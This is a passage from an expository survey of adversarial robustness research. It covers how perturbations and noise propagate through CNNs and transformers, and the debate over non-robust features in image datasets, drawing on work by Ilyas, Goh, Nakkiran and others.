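Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, found instead that perturbations grew little until the last layer. They tested VGG-19, SENet-154, Inception-ResNet V2, DenseNet-201 and ResNet V2-50 on 1,000 images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They generated the adversarial versions using another network, ResNet-18. At selected layers, they measured the Euclidean distance between the clean and changed activations, divided by the number of activations, and the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two activation vectors.

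In every network except ResNet V2-50, the Euclidean measure stayed small through the convolutional layers and rose sharply at the final fully connected layer, most of all in VGG-19. In these networks, the cosine distance rose unevenly in the middle layers and fell almost to zero at the end. ResNet V2-50 finished with a comparatively small Euclidean change and a large cosine distance.

The Euclidean measure exaggerates the jump. If each of n activations changes by c, the distance is c√n, and dividing by n gives c/√n. A convolutional layer with 260,000 activations would score 36 times lower than a final layer with 200 logits, even if every activation changed by the same amount. The measure is also not scaled by the size of the clean activations, and the logits of a confident classifier tend to be large. A small cosine distance at the final layer means the change was either small relative to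 the logits or mostly in the same direction as the logit vector, which rescales the logits without changing the label.

Yoon and colleagues replaced DenseNet-201's fully connected layer with a convolutional one, which made almost no difference because both compute weighted sums. In a second test, they added a nonlinearity that shrinks negative outputs. This made the Euclidean change smaller and the angle larger, much as in ResNet V2-50, but accuracy on the strongest fast-gradient (FGSM) images fell only from 32.0% to 30.7%. The same network can thus show a late jump or a much smaller one with about the same fragility, so the jump probably reflects the scale of the logits more than where the decision goes wrong.

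A denoiser helped some architectures more than others. On those same images, a U-net raised accuracy from 33.8% to 69.2% for ResNet V2-50 and from 27.7% to 52.0% for VGG-19. Yoon and colleagues suggest that ResNet V2-50 separates classes by angle and the other networks by length. They caution that all the attacks came from a ResNet, which may have affected the comparison.

Early layers matter even when the largest change appears in later ones. Sivamani (2019), in *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that an attacker's limit applies only to the pixels, not the activations. The paper reproduces an example from Xie and colleagues in which a perturbation invisible in a photograph shows up as obvious noise in the activations of a ResNet-50. *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations* (2024) reports that perturbing selected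 combinations of channels in shallow layers was enough to disrupt the whole model. (A channel is the set of activations that one small group of weights produces across the picture.) Different attacks did most of their damage through the same combinations, although they altered the hidden activations by different amounts. Channels with larger weights tended to be more vulnerable.

### Errors at every layer

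Rounding gives another way to study the effect of depth. Storing a network's numbers with fewer bits saves memory, but every layer then adds a small error of its own. Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, imitated these errors with independent random noise in every weight matrix and in the activations entering it. The noise was a fixed fraction η of the typical size of the numbers in each place. The amplification is the change in the output probabilities per unit of noise:

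G = √(2 · KL(p ‖ p̃)) / η

Here p and p̃ are the output probabilities without and with the noise, and η is small. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over inputs and noise. It measures how much two probability distributions differ.

Independent errors partly cancel, so their squares add rather than their sizes. If each of D layers contributes an error of size e at the output, the total is typically e·√D, so sixteen layers produce four times the error of one. In plain fully connected networks with 32 units per layer, G grew at roughly this rate, with a fitted exponent of 0.55 rather than 0.5.

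Most of this growth is accumulation. In a separate measurement with rounding errors, each layer of the plain networks multiplied the incoming error by only 1.01 to 1.05. At those rates, twenty layers enlarge an early error by a factor of 1.2 to 2.7.

Residual networks can avoid the accumulation if their blocks have the right scale. Suppose each block computes h + s·F(h), where s sets the weight of the block's contribution. Each block increases G² by an amount proportional to s². With s = 1/√D, the D blocks together add a constant amount, so G should stop growing with depth. As a control, Tarawneh kept s at 1/√8 at every depth, which makes the two designs identical at eight layers. Tarawneh measured the noise level that brought accuracy halfway down to chance. In the scaled networks, this level rose from 38% at 8 layers to 41% at 64. In the control, it fell from 38% to 20% over the same range,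 so a residual connection alone was not enough.

Normalising the activations before each block has a similar effect. The running sum grows with depth while each block's output stays the same size, so errors in later blocks are smaller relative to the sum. The table converts Tarawneh's fitted exponents into the change in G when depth quadruples. A vision transformer is a transformer whose input is patches of an image.

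| Trained network | G after quadrupling the depth |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, plain | × 2.1 |
| Fully connected, residual, fixed scale | × 1.5 |
| Fully connected, residual, scale 1/√D | × 0.92 |
| Convolutional, plain | × 0.96 |
| Convolutional, residual, unscaled | × 1.1 |
| Vision transformer, normalised before each block | × 0.92 |
| The same, with scale 1/√D | × 0.85 |
| Vision transformer, normalised after each block | × 1.06 |

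The square-root law holds only if a layer passes errors on at a constant relative size. By that reasoning, plain convolutional networks should also have followed the law, but they didn't. Tarawneh concludes that training had shifted them towards damping errors slightly. All these networks were small, and the convolutional and transformer results come from three training runs each.

G varied far more among ready-made language models. In GPT-2, an older family of OpenAI models, it fell from 7.3 in the 12-layer version to 3.4 in the 48-layer version. The deeper versions are also wider, so depth may not be the cause. Pythia-70M, an open research model with just 6 layers, had a G of 85 and already responded nonlinearly to noise of 0.2%. Measuring the change in probabilities matters here because most of the logit vector in the two smallest Pythia models is a shift common to all logits, which the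 softmax ignores. Dividing by the length of the full logit vector makes the change look three to six times smaller than it is after subtracting the shift.

A network that tolerates accumulated random error may still be highly vulnerable to adversarial changes. Tarawneh's most tolerant vision transformer had 32 layers, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell halfway to chance only when the noise in every layer reached 55%. The standard CIFAR-10 classifier that Salvatore and colleagues cite had zero robust accuracy under pixel changes of about 3% of the brightness range. These are different networks, but the kinds of disturbance also differ. Rounding errors start in many places, are independent of one another and spread over all directions, so G, like χ in random networks, is an average that can hide growth in a few directions. An adversarial change starts at the input, which Tarawneh left untouched,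 and the attacker chooses its direction for its combined effect on all the later layers.

### Damping and sharp edges in transformers

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Each attention block and each feed-forward block adds its output to that vector, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, shortened one token's vector slightly at the input and recorded how far the vectors of other tokens moved at every later point. The inputs were sequences of 64 random tokens, each repeated once. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the other vectors moved in proportion to the change as long as it shortened the first vector by less than about a tenth. Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL also responded proportionally to small changes, over a hundredfold range of sizes. Even the smallest changes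 in that range therefore affected other tokens.

In Gemma, the effect on the token that the model links most strongly to the perturbed one built up gradually. It jumped at the attention blocks of layers 6 and 22 and rose sharply in the last two layers, mainly through the feed-forward blocks. These are absolute distances, however. Luick also measured the angle between the original and the changed vector, and found that the change is nearly perpendicular to the original. For a perpendicular change of relative size E, the cosine of the angle is 1/√(1 + E²), so

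1 − cos φ ≈ E²/2

and the angle tracks the relative change. Luick reports the jumps at layers 6 and 22 for both measures but the sharp final rise only for the absolute distance. The likeliest reading is that the whole vector lengthens in the last two layers and takes the change with it. Some of the earlier growth is also transmission, since the other token's vector starts out unchanged and moves only once attention carries the effect across.

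Larger changes can affect the output unevenly. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the last token's vector after the first layer for two prompts. They then replaced that vector with blends of the two recorded vectors, going from one to the other in 50 steps, and measured how far the final layer's output moved. One pair of prompts described a house at the end of a street and broke off after "was very" or "was in", which call for different continuations. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, the output barely moved at first, changed sharply partway through, then barely moved again. For prompts that differed only in a near-synonym, the output moved at an almost constant rate.

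The researchers interpret the flat stretches as stable regions, where the model damps changes, and the jump as the path crossing a border between them. A path with flat stretches must also have steep ones, because the output has to get from one end to the other. If the output covers only a tenth of the distance in the first 40% of the path and another tenth in the last 40%, it has to cover the remaining 80% in the middle fifth, at four times the average rate.

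Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books, the jumps were sharper in larger models and after longer training. Models with random weights showed almost straight lines, so training creates the damping as well as the edges. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. They also found that hundreds or thousands of gates (units that scale other units' outputs) in Qwen2-0.5B's last layer changed sign along a path with a single jump. Counting the linear regions that a path crosses, as *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* did for image classifiers, is therefore a poor way to find where the output changes.

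Luick's proportional response is consistent with these regions. A small change can have a proportional but weak effect inside a region, and testing a shift of a few per cent gives little information about an edge halfway to another prompt's vector. The blends do not establish that transformers are fragile, because the path between two prompts is long and nobody optimised its direction. An attacker would look for the nearest edge. An approximate explanation that replaces a layer's activations could also cross an edge by accident.

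### When changes grow and when they shrink

The best evidence for gradual growth comes from Liao and colleagues, who measured the size of optimised changes in Inception v3 relative to the signal and compared them with random noise. Growth concentrated in the last layers appears mainly in absolute distances. In Yoon's networks and in Gemma, much of this late growth may reflect growth in the signal itself, although a late rise in absolute size can still change a label if the gaps between the logits do not widen with it. Random errors accumulate in plain fully connected networks, but their combined effect stays level or declines with depth in most of the trained convolutional networks and transformers that Tarawneh tested.

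The same training can make a network shrink typical changes to its input and amplify deliberately chosen ones. A classifier has to discard most of the variation between pictures of the same class, which means shrinking changes in a great many directions. It also has to respond strongly to the few patterns that separate one class from another. An attack can succeed by moving the picture along those patterns, so how fragile the decision is depends on which patterns the network has learned to use.

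## What are robust and non-robust features, and are they really in the data?

Training lowers a classifier's loss on ordinary pictures, and any pattern that helps predict the label will lower it, whether it is the outline of an ear or a faint texture spread over thousands of pixels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that common collections of photographs contain many patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the picture can reverse. If they are right, a network with no faults could still be fragile because it had learned everything that predicts the label.

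### Usefulness with and without an attacker

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that assigns a number to a picture, shifted and scaled so that over the data its mean is 0 and its mean square is 1. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over labelled pictures. The left side is at most 1. For robust usefulness, an attacker first alters each picture in whichever allowed way harms the feature most. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if

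E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

where the minimum is over the set Δ(x) of allowed perturbations δ. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition with a ρ clearly above 0 but does not reach even γ = 0 in the second. The attacker can therefore turn its average agreement with the label into disagreement.

What people can see enters these formulas only through the choice of Δ. For a linear feature, the effect of that choice is easy to calculate. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, took f(x) = a·x / s, where a is a list of weights and s is the root mean square of a·x over the data. An attacker with limit ε can lower y · a·x by at most ε · ‖a‖\*. Here ‖a‖\* is the l2 size of the weights if the limit is an l2 limit, and the sum of their absolute values if it is an l-infinity limit. So

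robust usefulness = usefulness − ε · ‖a‖\* / s

and every useful linear feature becomes non-robust once ε is large enough. The norm matters too. Take the average of all 3,072 values in a small colour photograph, and suppose that one class typically lies 0.02 above the midpoint and the other 0.02 below. An l2 limit of 0.5 lets an attacker move this average by 0.009, so the feature is robust. An l-infinity limit of 8/255 lets an attacker move it by 0.031, so the same feature is non-robust. Researchers use both limits routinely.

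### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task in which the most accurate classifier is bound to be fragile. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other features are weak, for example 10,000 independent normal variables, each with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1.

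The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 features keeps the mean at 0.03y but shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time, and a classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on that average.

An attacker who can change every number by up to 0.06 can shift each weak feature by that amount against the label. This shift is small compared with the feature's spread of 1, but it changes the mean of the average to −0.03y and reduces the average's accuracy to 0.13%. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.94 at worst, so its sign is still right 95% of the time. Under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, the usefulness of the average falls from 0.95 to −0.95, while that of the strong feature falls from 0.90 to 0.84. If the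 limit were 0.02, the average would count as robust, and its sign would still be right 84% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no way of combining the features avoids this. After the attack, the weak features of a +1 example look exactly like those of an ordinary −1 example, while the strong feature is still +1 in 95% of cases. In unattacked data, an example with a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of −1 is nearly always a −1 example, and 5% of −1 examples look like that. A classifier that predicts +1 for this combination gets 95% of the attacked +1 examples right but 5% of the ordinary −1 examples wrong, a ratio of 19 to 1. Robust accuracy can therefore be at most 19 times the ordinary error rate. A classifier with 99% accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. Using the strong feature alone gives 95% for both.

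More training data would not help here, because the conflict is in the distribution itself. But the conflict disappears if the strong feature is always right. Ilyas and colleagues describe such a case, in which a classifier could be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust but ordinary training still produces a fragile one. Tsipras and colleagues studied real data by training linear classifiers on handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised accuracy and lowered robustness.

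Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two classes with normal distributions, where a single measurement can be a non-robust feature if its spread is small. For example, let the class averages be ±1 on one measurement and ±0.1 on another, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.05. The second measurement separates the classes better, since its averages lie two standard deviations from the midpoint rather than one. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. It is right 98.7% of the time, but a change of l2 size 0.125 can flip its label for an input at a class average.

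For a slightly simplified version of this problem, they proved that training against a weak l2 attacker has the same effect as adding variance to every measurement, with the largest proportional increase in the measurements that had little variance. One setting of their formula changes the weights to 0.84 and 0.85. Accuracy then falls to 86.4%, and the change needed to flip the label grows to 0.77. Fragility here comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance. A change of 0.1 in the second measurement is large relative to the spread of the data, but small by the attacker's measure.

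### A training set from a robust network's features

Both of these tasks are invented. To find out whether photographs contain non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove them from CIFAR-10. They could not edit features directly, so they used a trained network to select them. They trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image classifier, adversarially against changes of l2 size up to 0.5. Spread evenly across an image's pixel values, a change of 0.5 is about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255 per value. The logits depend only on the activations of the last hidden layer, so they treated these activations, g(x), as the network's features.

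For each training picture x, they then picked another training picture at random and altered its pixels over 1,000 steps of gradient descent to minimise

‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

where x_r is the altered picture. They gave x_r the label of x. The robust network's features in x_r thus match the label. Whatever else the randomly picked picture contained should be unrelated to the label, provided that the optimisation leaves it alone. (The researchers state this as an assumption.) They also built a version that started from random noise instead of a picture. Finally, they trained new classifiers on the altered pictures in the ordinary way, without any attacks, and tested them on the normal CIFAR-10 test set.

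| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust network's features, from pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, robust network's features, from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary, standard network's features, from pictures | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
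| Ordinary, standard network's features, from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training pictures raised robust accuracy at the smaller limit from 4% to 48%. The last two rows are a control in which an ordinary network supplied the features. Classifiers trained on those pictures gained no robustness, so altering the pictures was not what made the others robust. Classifiers with different architectures gave the same results, so the altered pictures do not merely encode the first network's weights. The researchers also tried attacks of up to 2,500 steps and a second loss function, and robust accuracy fell by no more than 2%.

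The new classifiers were still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, partly because their robustness did not fully carry over to new pictures. At the smaller limit, their robust accuracy was 77.33% on the altered training pictures, 62.49% on test pictures altered in the same way, and 48.27% on normal test pictures.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the construction and found only limited robustness under AutoAttack with an l-infinity limit. This does not contradict an l2 result, because a feature can be robust under one limit and not under another. But it is a reason to specify what the features are robust to when calling the altered pictures a collection of robust features.

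### Pictures that look mislabelled

The second experiment tested whether a classifier can learn from non-robust features alone. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, then chose a target class for each training picture. The target was random in one version and the next class on the list in the other, so every bird became a "cat" and every deer a "dog". They used 100 steps of PGD, with an l2 limit of 0.5, to alter each picture so that the classifier would assign it to the target class, and replaced the true label with the target. To a person, the altered pictures look like normal photographs with wrong labels. They then trained a new classifier from scratch on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

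They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine kinds of animal, using an l2 limit of 3.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With random targets, a picture of a deer is equally likely to have any label, so its visible content doesn't help predict the label, except for anything the perturbation adds to it. With fixed targets, each class always gets the same wrong label, and deer are labeled as dogs. A classifier that relied on visible content would fit these training labels perfectly, but it would call every deer in the test set a dog and score close to 0%. The 43.7% with fixed targets is therefore stronger evidence than the 63.3% with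 random targets, even though it is lower.

The researchers also scored the classifiers trained on the fixed-target set against the shifted labels, under which "dog" is the right answer for a deer. As a control, they repeated the procedure with perturbations from an adversarially trained network.

| Source of the perturbations | Random targets, true labels | Fixed targets, true labels | Fixed targets, shifted labels |
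|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained network | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

Perturbations of this size seldom change a robust network's prediction, so they should leave most of the predictive patterns in place. The new classifier learned to match the visible content with the wrong labels. This result rules out the possibility that relabelling, or optimised perturbations of any kind, would produce the 43.7%. When the perturbations came from an ordinary network, the new classifier's predictions matched them more often than they matched the animal's shape, although the shape predicted the training labels equally well.

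The classifiers trained on the random and fixed sets scored 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of similar photographs. Their success therefore does not depend on researchers having reused the same test pictures for years.

Non-robust features would also explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another, as happened in the 2013 experiments on digits. Two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn some of the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from that set, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinary networks of the same architecture.

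### Did visible cues leak in?

The online journal Distill published six comments on the paper in August 2019. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in their overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that two commenters, both sceptical at first, independently rebuilt the mislabelled-picture experiment and got it to work, and that none of the commenters' attempts at replication failed.

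Goh, one of the two, looked for another explanation of the result. A perturbation too small to reverse a robust feature can still shift it slightly. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. If the labels are assigned at random, the feature is unrelated to them at first. The attack then moves the feature in every picture by 0.1 towards its value for the assigned label. This creates a weak but consistent correlation that a new classifier can learn.

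To measure this leakage, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) took ten linear features from a robust linear model, checked mathematically that they were robust to l2 changes of 0.25, and trained a linear classifier on these features alone. With random targets, the classifier reached 23.5% on normal test pictures. The full network of Ilyas and colleagues reached 63.3%, so leakage could account for a good part of that result, and more complex robust features might leak more. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but 88% matches the figure Ilyas and colleagues give for Restricted ImageNet.) With fixed targets, the same test gave 6.81%, which is below chance. The cat-and-dog feature then starts at −1 relative to the assigned label, and the attack moves it only to −0.9, so it still points away from that label and misleads the classifier. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom,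 Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept the concern and say it was one of the main reasons they built the fixed-target set.

### Is the definition too loose?

Goh's other comment identified a problem with the definition itself. When Goh plotted a natural set of linear features for telling trucks from frogs, the less robust ones also tended to be less useful, and no single feature was clearly both useful and non-robust. Such a feature can be made by adding up many weak features, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, or by mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. For example, the robust feature might have a usefulness of 0.8 and lose at most 0.1 under attack, while the fragile one has a usefulness of 0 and loses up to 2. If the two are uncorrelated, their sum divided by √2 has a usefulness of 0.57. If one perturbation can harm both at once, the mixture's robust usefulness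 is −0.92. The mixture therefore meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, although all of its usefulness comes from the robust feature.

Engstrom and colleagues agree that the definition allows such mixtures but argue that the fixed-target experiment excludes them. An attack on the mixture would reverse only its useless part. The robust part would still correspond to the original class, so the new classifier would learn the robust part with the wrong label and fail on normal pictures.

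Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, went further and called the definition vacuous. For any robust feature f, one can define a function that equals f on every real photograph and has the opposite sign on slightly altered versions that never occur in the data. This function is as useful as f but non-robust. Every dataset with a robust feature therefore has a non-robust one by definition, so the definition alone is not evidence about photographs. That evidence comes from the experiments, which concern patterns that networks actually learn.

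### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran's main objection was experimental. An ordinary attack may pick up useful patterns along the way. Pushing a dog towards "plane", for instance, might make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran designed an attack to avoid this. It used the target network together with ten others of the same type, trained from different random starting weights. Every step moved the picture towards the wrong label for the target network and towards the true label for the other ten:

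step direction = −(gradient of the target network's loss for the wrong label + average gradient of the other networks' losses for the true label)

The table compares this with ordinary PGD. The first result column gives the share of attacks that made the target network return the chosen wrong label, and the second gives the share for a newly trained network. The last two columns give the accuracy of classifiers trained on the resulting fixed-target sets.

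| Attack | Target network | New network | Training on the set, true labels | Training on the set, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, l-infinity 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, l2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, l2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's adversarial examples fooled the target network nearly every time but hardly ever fooled a new one, and new classifiers trained on them learned nothing about normal photographs. A network can therefore have weaknesses of its own that do not correspond to anything useful in the data. These weaknesses can occur at the same perturbation sizes and close to photographs of every class.

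Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to deny this. They distinguish two cases. If a network is sensitive to directions that have no use on real pictures, better training might remove the problem, but if those directions are useful, removing faults would not be enough. They claim that the second case explains at least part of the vulnerability, and they had already allowed for other causes in a footnote to the original paper. They also take Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, since the perturbations that do not transfer are also the ones that networks can learn nothing from.

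A second part of their reply is weaker. They note that their classifiers trained on the fixed-target set followed the non-robust patterns more often than the visible content (43.7% to 16.2%). In Nakkiran's replication with ordinary PGD, the l2 attack produced a smaller gap (33.2% to 27.3%), even though its limit was five times as large, and the l-infinity attack reversed the result (23.7% to 40.4%). New classifiers learned something useful from the perturbations in all three cases, but whether they followed it more often than the visible content depended on the set-up.

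Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile when the data contain no fragile pattern. In one task, each picture is almost entirely black or white, with pixel values near −1 or 1 and slight noise, and 10% of the pictures have wrong labels. A classifier that adds up the pixels withstands changes of 0.9 to every value. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test picture. The network was robust when training stopped after a single pass through the data. To memorise a wrong label, the network has to give opposite answers to two nearly identical pictures, which makes it sensitive to tiny differences.

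Nakkiran derived an unwelcome practical consequence from the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues by renaming the labels. Suppose someone perturbs every training picture towards the next class but leaves all the labels correct. Nobody checking the training set by eye would see anything wrong, but a classifier trained on it should call cats birds and dogs deer, and mislabel pictures in this way about 43.7% of the time.

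### Learning from another network's mistakes

In another comment, Eric Wallace suggested that adversarial perturbations might not be essential to the result. Wallace trained a new network on images that an earlier model had misclassified, using that model's wrong labels, and the new network still did well on the true test set. Training on a model's guesses about an unrelated dataset also worked: a network learned to recognise digits from pictures of clothing labelled with a digit model's guesses. On this reading, training on the mislabelled pictures indirectly copies what the first network learned into the second.

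Engstrom and colleagues answer that this is close to their own hypothesis. If a mediocre classifier labels green pictures "frog", a new network trained on those labels will learn to connect green with frogs, which is partly correct. Copying a network's features helps on normal photographs only if those features are useful there. They also cite Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which match the first network's answers as well as ordinary ones do, yet a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Matching the first network's answers is therefore not enough for a new network to learn something useful, and the kind of perturbation matters.

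The two remaining comments were mostly about what to call robust. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer regarded non-robust features as one case of a general problem, in which networks rely on superficial correlations that fail when conditions change. They described networks that learn to classify pictures from only the finest detail, which people cannot interpret. Reiichiro Nakano found that an adversarially trained network was much better than an ordinary one at style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. That fits the idea that robust features are closer to what people see, but Engstrom and colleagues also got style transfer to work with the early layers of an ordinary network. Those layers turned out to be almost as robust as the early layers of the adversarially trained one.

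### Other kinds of learning

All the experiments so far measured usefulness by training a classifier on labelled pictures. Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything else. They pointed to backdoors, in which someone adds a meaningless mark to the training pictures of one class. A classifier learns to rely on the mark, even though the mark is not a property of the class.

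They built robust and non-robust training sets by matching the activations of networks trained with labels, as in the first experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. Then they trained new networks on these sets by three methods that need no labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar activations to altered versions of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing patches, and in a diffusion model, it learns to remove added noise. To test what each network had learned, they trained a linear classifier on its activations. They reported relative usefulness, which is the accuracy after training on the robust or non-robust set divided by the accuracy after training on normal pictures.

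On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, ordinary training with labels gave a relative usefulness of 0.880 for the robust set and 0.645 for the non-robust set. With a diffusion model, the figures were 0.861 and 0.141. On CIFAR-10, the worst result across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. Adversarial examples made for a network trained by one method also rarely fooled networks trained by another. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

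The non-robust features may have carried over poorly to other methods more because of the optimisation's starting point than because they came from networks trained with labels. The robust features also came from such networks, and they carried over well. Li and colleagues show example pictures that started from random noise, and the non-robust ones still look like noise. In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, starting from noise instead of pictures cut the accuracy of networks trained with labels on the non-robust set from 87.68% to 45.60%, perhaps because the pictures no longer resembled photographs. A method that learns by reconstructing pictures could do even worse on such a set, whatever features the pictures contain.

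The comparison with backdoors is also limited, because a backdoor predicts the label only where someone has added the mark. The classifiers trained on fixed targets scored 43.7% on unaltered photographs, so the patterns they had learned were already there. Li and colleagues also use a different definition, calling a feature truly useful only if it helps under every method of learning. Ilyas and colleagues require only a correlation with the label, which a pattern can easily have without helping under every method.

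### Real patterns or artefacts?

A pattern can predict labels in new photographs and still be a product of the instrument that detects it. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, illustrates this with lens flares and the Gibbs phenomenon, the ripples that appear beside a sharp edge when a sum of smooth waves approximates it. A flare is good evidence of a bright light in front of the camera, but it is not an object in the scene, and a scientist would normally try to remove it. Some non-robust features might likewise be artefacts of deep learning, and others might be real properties that people do not perceive.

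Buckner connects this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald seen before that date is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because they have always used it. W. V. Quine added that evolution has shaped human judgements of similarity, which gives some reason to trust them but doesn't prove that no other way of classifying would work. A neural network does not share that history, and Buckner suggests that it may have found other classifications that predict well. (Nakkiran's reversed feature resembles "grue": it agrees with an ordinary feature wherever anyone has looked and differs elsewhere.)

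Success on new photographs cannot show whether non-robust features are real patterns or artefacts, because a network relying on a useful artefact would succeed there too. Perturbations transfer between architectures, which is evidence against artefacts peculiar to one network, but the networks all learned from labelled pictures in much the same way and could share an artefact. Li and colleagues found that perturbations rarely transfer between methods of learning. This fits the artefact view better, though networks that detect different real patterns would give the same result. Buckner leaves the question open and calls for a systematic theory of the artefacts that deep networks produce.

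### Which claims survive

Good evidence supports the claim that small perturbations of photographs contain patterns from which a new network can learn to label unaltered photographs. This is the claim that non-robust features exist, stated without the formal definition. The best evidence is the fixed-target experiment, which Goh and Nakkiran both replicated. Leakage of robust features does not explain its results. These patterns belong to the data in the sense that they correlate with the labels of unaltered photographs, but which of them count as non-robust depends on the set of allowed perturbations.

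Non-robust features explain some adversarial examples but not all. Memorised label errors can make a network fragile, Nakkiran's special attack finds weaknesses specific to one network, and even untrained networks, which have learned no features, are fragile. Half or more of Nakkiran's PGD examples made a new network return the same wrong label, so ordinary attacks evidently exploit patterns that networks share. None of these experiments measures how much of an ordinary attack's success comes from useful patterns and how much from faults of the particular network.

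The claim that non-robust features are useful in general has the least support. The evidence for it comes from classifiers trained on labelled photographs, and the only broad test of other methods found evidence against it, subject to the reservation about noise-like pictures. Researchers still find new roles for the concept. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) studied attacks that reconstruct training pictures from a trained model. They attribute protection against these attacks to the model's non-robust features rather than to a weaker dependence on the training data.

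## How does storing many features in few units make them interfere?

Besides non-robust features in the photographs, another explanation for fragility is how a network stores what it has learned. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Stevinson and colleagues use two examples to show how common this is. ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 activations, and the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 possible tokens from 4,096 activations. Each logit has its own direction, but ResNet-18's 512-dimensional layer has room for only 512 perpendicular directions, so some of the 1,000 must overlap. When one feature is active, features whose directions overlap with it receive a false signal, called interference.

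Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in 2022, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, with networks small enough to inspect completely. The input is a list of numbers, each standing for one property of an imagined picture (a "feature" in papers on superposition). The network squeezes the list into a smaller number of units and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction the network uses both to store one property and to read it back.

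### Two properties on one unit

Suppose that a network has two units for four properties, which say how strongly a picture resembles a cat, a ship, a dog and a truck:

unit 1 = cat − ship

unit 2 = dog − truck

The directions for "cat" and "ship" are opposite, as are those for "dog" and "truck". If the picture contains only a cat, with strength 0.7, unit 1 is 0.7. The readout for "ship" is −0.7, which the ReLU replaces with zero, so the network recovers all four numbers correctly. If the picture contains a cat and a ship, each with strength 0.7, their contributions to unit 1 cancel and the network loses both.

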